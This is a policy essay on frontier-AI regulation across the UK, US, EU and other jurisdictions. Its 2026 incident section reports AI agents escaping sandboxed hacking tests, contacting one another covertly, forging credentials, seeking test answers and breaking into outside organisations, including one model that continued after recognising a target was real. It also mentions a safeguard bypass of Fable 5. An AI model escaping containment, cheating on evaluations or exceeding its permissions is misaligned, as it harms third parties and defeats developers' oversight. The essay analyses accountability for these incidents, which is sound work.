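Suppose a British firm uses a general-purpose model to build an app that questions people with a fever and advises them whether to go to hospital. Because the firm intends the app for a medical purpose, the app is a medical device and the firm is its manufacturer. The firm must register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), analyse its risks and gather clinical evidence that it works. Unless the app is in the lowest risk class, an independent body must also check it before the firm can sell it.

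The firm's duties continue after the sale. If the app tells a patient with sepsis to stay at home and the patient dies, the firm must report the death to the MHRA within ten days. It must report a serious threat to public health within two days and other serious incidents within fifteen. The MHRA can demand information, stop sales and order a recall.

The company that trained the model has none of these duties. The MHRA said in 2023 that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. The model is a component of the app, and the app's manufacturer is responsible for the whole product. If the developer releases an update that makes the model less cautious about fevers, the manufacturer has to notice the change, repeat its tests and correct the app. The manufacturer can get advance warning, test results or continued access to the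 old version only if the developer agrees, and a small firm has little bargaining power.

The MHRA could take the fever app off the market, but people could still ask a general chatbot running on the same model about their fevers. If somebody asked that model how to make a pathogen more infectious, the MHRA's device rules would not apply. The US Food and Drug Administration also defines medical devices by their intended use, so it has similarly little power over model developers.

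### Testing by agreement in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and tells developers what it finds. Narayan says it has more than a hundred technical experts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the institute, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the Fable 5 model's safeguards before its launch.

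The institute cannot demand access to a model, require changes or block a release. Its access also depends on the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the US from examining frontier models. The institute has since resumed its work, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that this followed talks with developers and the US government. A British law could give the institute a right of access, but an American company would struggle to comply if the US government forbade it.

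### The missing AI bill

In July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, no such bill had appeared, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, but it lacks government support, and bills of this kind rarely become law.

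The government has instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services such as energy and transport. On 12 October 2026, Narayan promised to look at the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. She added that any reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of such incidents.

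A week later, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that secondary legislation and consultation would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Such discretion would go well beyond what Polo had criticised.

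In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece written after MPs debated the bill in late November, Miller describes the clause more narrowly. He says it would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while reports of near misses would be voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company, HelmGuard, monitors its own AI agents, and he wants businesses that use agents to know what theirs are doing.

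Even on Smith's reading, a power to inspect developers would not by itself require them to assess a model before release. The government has also resisted more centralised regulation. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* describes its rejection of a single regulator for cybersecurity and peers' attempts to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach may not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He wants to take up the subject during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

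### Washington's attempts to override state laws

For most of 2025 and early 2026, the US administration put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into proposing safety duties of its own. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

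The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The federal government needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling to override one, and so far it has none that overrides the state frontier AI laws. It can still discourage states from passing new ones. In February 2026, the White House told a leading Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill in the state. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate.

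On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations on AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as a short document with seven headings that called for a light-touch national framework to replace existing and future state AI laws. A simple ban on state AI laws had already failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill.

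The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced in July 2026, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all require transparency and incident reports, but only the Illinois law requires outside audits. States could still make rules for deployers and users.

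On 19 November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed making it a minimum standard that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who had not accepted the changes.

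Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill, so they would need Republican votes to get a bill to Trump for his signature.

At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of CCIA, a technology industry group, argued that differing state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, on a proposal to suspend state powers for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Schruers's point is fair for laws about hiring or children's safety, which can affect small firms, but weaker for frontier laws, whose heaviest duties apply only to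 a few large developers.

### Testing agreements and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much the same work as Britain's institute. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. CSIS links the administration's growing interest in safety to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April after the model reportedly found thousands of software weaknesses by itself.

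Trump responded with another executive order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a three-step process. Officials first develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Finally, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

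The order bases this category on hacking ability alone. A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking would not have to be covered, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement. The threshold is also secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model exceeds it.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. The president could hardly have created one this way anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support it, as Just Security points out. The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Only the participating companies would see the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

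### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after Trump signed the June order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
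| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction also applied to foreigners living in the US and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

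*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

It is legally uncertain whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country. That rule would fit fairly well if Anthropic gave a foreign engineer the model's parameters, but an ordinary user sees only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* regards treating those answers as a release of the model's technology as "a considerable stretch", and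 notes that officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Lutnick also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but his restriction covered foreigners from every country.

The government could plausibly reply that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology, and that a foreign company could send the model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but he points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Its members evidently doubted that existing law covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

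The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model had demonstrated how to exploit one weakness, and that all eight other models the company tested could do the same, including older and cheaper ones. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little or nothing to limit what attackers could do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported its position in an open letter.

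Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The parties negotiated these terms in private, so other developers could not use them to judge what the government would accept.

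### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, and makes the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the steps together let the government set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it, even though no single step created a licence.

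His best evidence besides Fable 5 is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners and waited until July for approval to release it broadly. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, came close to confirming this in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

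"Licensing" is still not quite accurate, because under an ordinary licensing law every developer knows that it must apply, roughly what it must prove and how to challenge a refusal. In the US, a developer that releases a model without asking breaks no published rule, though it may receive a letter. Conner works for a think tank generally aligned with the Democrats, and his worries about favouritism reflect his distrust of this president. But he accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions under clear rules.

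Some supporters of voluntary testing fear licensing for similar reasons. The James Madison Institute argues that companies can share new models with CAISI a few weeks early instead, and that any legal choke point will eventually become a tool of political power. This argument for leaving the law alone is weaker after June, when officials found a choke point without any new law.

### The Federal Trade Commission's consumer powers

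The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a clearer legal basis for investigating developers because it can act against business practices that are deceptive or unfair to consumers, whatever technology they involve. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

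If a developer advertised that outside experts test every model for help with biological weapons and then skipped the test, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. A developer that made no such promise would be harder to pursue, because the FTC would have to show that its conduct was unfair. Conduct is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This standard might cover a dangerous product, but it is harder to apply when the likely victims of a pathogen have never used the model.

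The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general rule. It normally seeks an order governing the company's future conduct, and the company faces penalties if it breaks that order. The FTC's subpoenas may matter more for extreme risk, because they can compel a developer to hand over internal evidence that CAISI receives only if the developer agrees. The FTC has also proposed a policy under which federal law would override some state AI laws, including Colorado's 2024 act.

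### Speed without published rules

The strongest argument for the British and American approach is that officials can adapt it quickly. Testers can add a new danger to their evaluations without waiting for legislators to define it. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, and Anthropic had a new filter running within three weeks. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, that speed could have prevented serious attacks. California's SB 53 gives officials no comparable way to stop a release.

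But officials can also act quickly on weak evidence. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. The restriction interrupted a product with hundreds of millions of users, and Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials had a good reason to treat Anthropic differently or were punishing a company already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

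Anthropic also had few ways to appeal. The June order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. The export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a company is mainly limited to constitutional claims and arguing that officials exceeded their powers. A lawsuit can easily outlast a model's commercial value. By contrast, the maker of the British fever app knows its duties and reporting deadlines in advance.

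There is some justification for keeping the questions in hacking tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. The same reasoning does not apply to the deadlines, the grounds for a restriction or the route of appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, but criticises the lack of disclosure.

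Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a settled process, and Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases. Congress could provide both without slowing the government's response. For example, it could let officials suspend a model immediately but make the order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, the government could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to defend its evidence in court by 26 June to keep the suspension in place.

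## The 2026 escapes of AI agents from test environments: who was answerable

Between April and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of at least four outside organisations during tests run by the two companies. The tests measured how well the models could hack, so the companies had switched off some of the safeguards used in the public versions. Neither company intended its agents to attack real targets or knew at the time that they were doing so.

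### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a site where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack on Hugging Face to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. Together, the two models produced more than 700 agents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

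OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, looking for weaknesses in test software. But the agents exploited an unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages, and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Some went looking for the answers to the test on Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages, 93% came from those 198. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores, because most of them already had an answer that OpenAI's marking program would accept.

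According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

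OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised program offline and closed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

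Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after a new alert, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

### Claude and the three organisations

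That announcement led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of these runs, affecting three organisations in all.

Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models, built the test environment. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

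Three Claude models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with a fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning identified the company as real, but it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it collected there to get further into that company's network.
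- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three cases by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest case dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything either.

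Other developers have had similar accidents. Meta has disclosed one, and Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test.

### What each company could have prevented

| Actor | Part in the incidents | What might have prevented or limited them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trained the models and ran the tests | Stopping the test after the alert on 27 June |
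| Anthropic | Trained the models and wrote the instructions | Checking for internet access, and reading the logs during the tests |
| Irregular | Supplied the test environment | The same checks |
| JFrog | Made the program that OpenAI's agents exploited | Finding the flaws earlier |
| Hugging Face | Hosted the data that the agents wanted | Fixing weaknesses in how it processed datasets |
| Hugging Face users | Left account credentials exposed on the internet | Keeping the credentials private |
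| The three organisations in Anthropic's report | Ran the systems that Claude entered | Stronger passwords and fewer unprotected entry points |

The developers look like the least-cost avoiders. OpenAI could have stopped all its agents at once on 27 June, which would have delayed a test. Anthropic or Irregular needed only to close one internet connection, whereas the owners of the 9,000 targets would each have had to find and fix their own weaknesses. JFrog and Hugging Face had reasons to look for flaws in their software anyway, but neither could have known that OpenAI's agents were about to exploit those flaws.

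Hugging Face probably limited the damage by noticing the attack within days. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. A developer's safeguards can therefore hinder defenders as well as other legitimate users, such as paint manufacturers and chemistry teachers.

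Responsibility is harder to divide between Anthropic and Irregular. Both could have checked the connection, and each may have assumed the other had, like the companies in the hiring example. Anthropic is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." California's SB 53 and the EU's model duties take roughly the same approach, since they bind the developer and leave it to control its evaluators by contract.

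### No customer and sometimes no release

None of these tests had a deployer in the ordinary sense, because no outside business was using the agents in its work. OpenAI's research model and one of the Claude models had not been released. Rules tied to sale or use, such as Colorado's law and China's filing rules, therefore barely applied. Under South Korea's act, OpenAI could argue that it had never provided its research model to anyone.

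GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but the agents in the test ran a version with reduced safeguards that ordinary customers could not buy. OpenAI believes the protections on its public service would have detected that the attack was unsafe, and Anthropic believes its own would have blocked Claude's attack. If they are right, an inspector who examined only the products on sale could have approved them all without finding the danger.

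### The EU's research exemption

Some duties in the EU's AI Act begin before a model is sold. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from development as well as from use. But another provision exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover real-world testing, and that its effect is unclear when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test.

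An agent that spends three days on another company's servers is in the real world in any ordinary sense. But OpenAI had not chosen to test its agents there, and the exclusion seems aimed at deliberate trials, such as driving an experimental car on public roads. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

The European Commission has given differing accounts of when the duties apply. It told Soares that they apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control and this affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious,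 saying the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

If the duties run from the start of training, the AI Office can object to a badly sealed test environment before anything goes wrong. Under the official's version, it has to wait for an escape. If two developers ran equally careless tests and an agent escaped from only one of them, only that developer would have broken the law.

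Some lawyers think the exemption leaves the Commission with no power over testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market, and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act, have also argued that current rules do not apply to research and testing.

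The Commission's case is probably weakest for the research model that did most of the damage. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, for research, and the company had no plan to sell it. The case might have been stronger if OpenAI had used the model to help run its products, since the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk.

The Commission has a better argument over GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption covers work done before a model is on the market, so it should not protect tests of a model already on sale in the EU. One GPT-5.6 agent ran commands on a Hugging Face server, and others copied rows of private data. The same reasoning would apply to any Claude model that Anthropic had released in the EU before the test. OpenAI could reply that its other model led the attack, but under Article 55 a provider's duty to assess the risks of testing a marketed model does not depend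 on that model having played the main part.

### The Commission's inquiries

In its first requests for information, on 29 August, the AI Office had already asked leading developers about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The same day, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

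Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and then sent more detailed questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent the questions on 6 November, but later press reports date the questions about the break-ins to October, so there may have been two rounds.

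According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the November questions covered how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. They also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but said that officials in Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and that developers do not always know what their own agents are doing. Benifei was blunter in The Next Web: "we learned of it from a corporate blog." Soares also reports that the Commission admitted that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an earlier escape in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

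Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced any proceedings by 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

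A fine would take longer because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, rules in force since 10 August let a company see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings first. The companies could also object that the break-ins they disclosed in July happened before 2 August, when the power to fine began. Their duties already applied by then, but the Commission would have a stronger case for fining later failures, such as an incomplete answer to its questions.

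The power to withdraw a model from the market is of little use here, because OpenAI never put its research model on the market and has already locked it away. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that the more important question is which powers could prevent a repeat of such incidents. He suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. Such an order would affect how the company runs its next test, though OpenAI or Anthropic would presumably challenge it under the research exemption.

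### California's test for a reportable incident

California's SB 53 avoids the EU's difficulty because its duties apply once a developer starts training a large enough model, whether or not it releases the model. But the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" leaves out most accidents that hurt nobody.

| Kind of incident | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters, causing death or injury | No | No |
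| A catastrophic risk results in actual harm | Probably not | Probably not |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not |

OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents for several days, but under the third category, California requires a report of lost control only if someone is killed or injured. Whether the second category applies is a little less clear. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the causes listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but nobody has reported harm anywhere near the definition's thresholds for casualties or property damage.

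The remaining question is whether the agents' conduct counts as deception. OpenAI's agents got round its network controls, exchanged messages without permission and forged administrator credentials for its internal software. Forging credentials is a fairly natural example of deception, but defeating a technical control is not the same as lying to a person. OpenAI's own analysis of what went wrong also does not list deception among the four main patterns, which are cheating on tasks, persisting with impossible ones, communicating without authorisation and adopting other agents' goals.

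If the agents did deceive OpenAI, the company would have trouble denying that this showed a higher catastrophic risk, because it has called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception should not help it much either, because this test was designed to measure hacking.

Anthropic's case is easier because Claude could get out without deceiving the company, through a connection that Anthropic and Irregular had left open by mistake. Under SB 53, Anthropic most likely had no duty to disclose the incident, even though Claude had taken credentials from real companies.

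The length of the reporting deadline also matters. If the activity OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June had counted as a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, in time for officials to ask why the test was still running. But New York's law was not yet in force. It also uses California's definition of an incident, so its shorter deadline will help only if that definition covers the early signs.

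California's Attorney General would have another way to act if a company promised in its safety framework to seal its test environments and then failed to. Virkkunen said in November that several US states were already investigating, though she did not say which ones or under what laws.

### Duties before release

The incidents are good evidence that a developer can harm outsiders before it has sold anything, even while doing safety work. Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued for supervising developers partly because of dangers inside the company, and their examples now look less speculative. The incidents also show that discovering such cases can depend on voluntary disclosure. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI had published an account of its own cases, and OpenAI realised that its agents had carried out the attack only after Hugging Face announced it.

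A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not cover the months before the discovery. To cover that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor tests as they run and stop them when an agent reaches something it shouldn't. Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised stronger isolation and closer monitoring. A legal duty would hold them to those promises and also bind competitors that have made none.

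Holding developers answerable for these accidents could discourage testing. A developer can avoid accidents in hacking tests by not running the tests, and can avoid having anything to report by not reading its old logs. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating a company more leniently if it promptly finds and reports its own accident, and more harshly if it ignores a warning. Under that approach, Anthropic would get some credit for its review, and OpenAI would have to explain its decision on 27 June.

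Nobody yet knows how often such accidents happen. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in every 23,500 it reviewed, but they come from one type of test at one company, and another developer might have looked less carefully. Most of the details come from the companies, although two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the behaviour of OpenAI's models.

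The incidents are also weak evidence of how dangerous agents are in ordinary use, because these agents had fewer safeguards than commercial ones and no grid operator or hospital had deployed them.

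## How the choice of actor affects accountability and enforcement

In the 2026 escapes, the developers were working almost alone, but most AI products involve several companies. For those products, the law's choice of actor determines who must try to prevent a disaster, who must report it and whom the authorities can punish.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue trains a frontier model. A start-up with 20 employees uses it to build an AI laboratory assistant that searches scientific papers, plans experiments and orders supplies. Anyone can open an account. One user gets serious help towards making a biological weapon, but a colleague becomes suspicious and the police arrest the user before an attack. What the user did is a crime in nearly every country, so the table covers only the companies.

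| Regime | Who had a duty beforehand | Who must report | Who can punish whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer, to assess and reduce the risk | The developer, to the AI Office, but probably only after actual harm | The Commission can fine the developer |
| California | The developer, to publish and follow a safety framework | The developer, to the Office of Emergency Services, but only after actual harm | The Attorney General can sue the developer |
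| New York and Illinois, once their laws apply | The developer, as in California, plus a yearly audit in Illinois | The developer, to state officials, but only after actual harm | The Attorney General can sue the developer |
| Colorado | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Texas | Nobody, unless a company intended to encourage such crimes | Nobody | The Attorney General, but only with proof of intent |
| South Korea | The developer, if its model counts as high-performance AI | The developer, to the ministry, on the same condition | The ministry can give the developer orders, then fine it for ignoring them |
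| China | The start-up, and the developer if it sells access in China | Either company, once it discovers the misuse | The internet regulator and other agencies can warn or suspend either company |
| UK | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody under an AI law |
| US federal government | Nobody, since testing is voluntary | Nobody | The FTC, if a company misled its customers |

The start-up is closest to the user, yet only China gives it a clear duty to prevent this misuse. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and an AI laboratory assistant would not be on its list of high-risk uses anyway. The American state laws do not clearly give the start-up this duty because it did not train the model.

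China is also the only place where a company must report the misuse even if the police prevented an attack. Under its 2023 rules, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law must restrict or suspend the user's service, keep records and tell the authorities. An early draft of California's SB 53 covered more incidents, but an amendment listed by the California Assembly limited several categories to those that "actually result in harm". The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger does not close this gap, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Such gaps are common. Of the 24 countries Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

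If the user had killed 60 people in an attack, the developer would have to report it in the EU and in all three states. The state laws would not punish the developer for the deaths. To penalize the developer, an attorney general would have to show that the company had broken a promise in its framework, misled the public or failed to file a document.

### Maximum penalties and the chance of discovery

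A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns about $95,000 a minute, so the maximum fines mean very different things to it.

| Regime | Maximum fine | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $1.5 billion, or 3% of revenue | 11 days |
| New York and Illinois, for a repeated violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| California, and a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 11 minutes |
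| South Korea | About $20,000 | 13 seconds |

California's Attorney General would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to match the EU's maximum. State legislatures had considered much larger penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, that would have meant up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

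The EU would rarely impose its full $1.5 billion fine. According to the European Commission, Article 101 requires it to set fines that reflect the gravity and duration of the violation, and to take account of a company's commitments under the Code of Practice. A developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may reduce, cancel or increase the fine.

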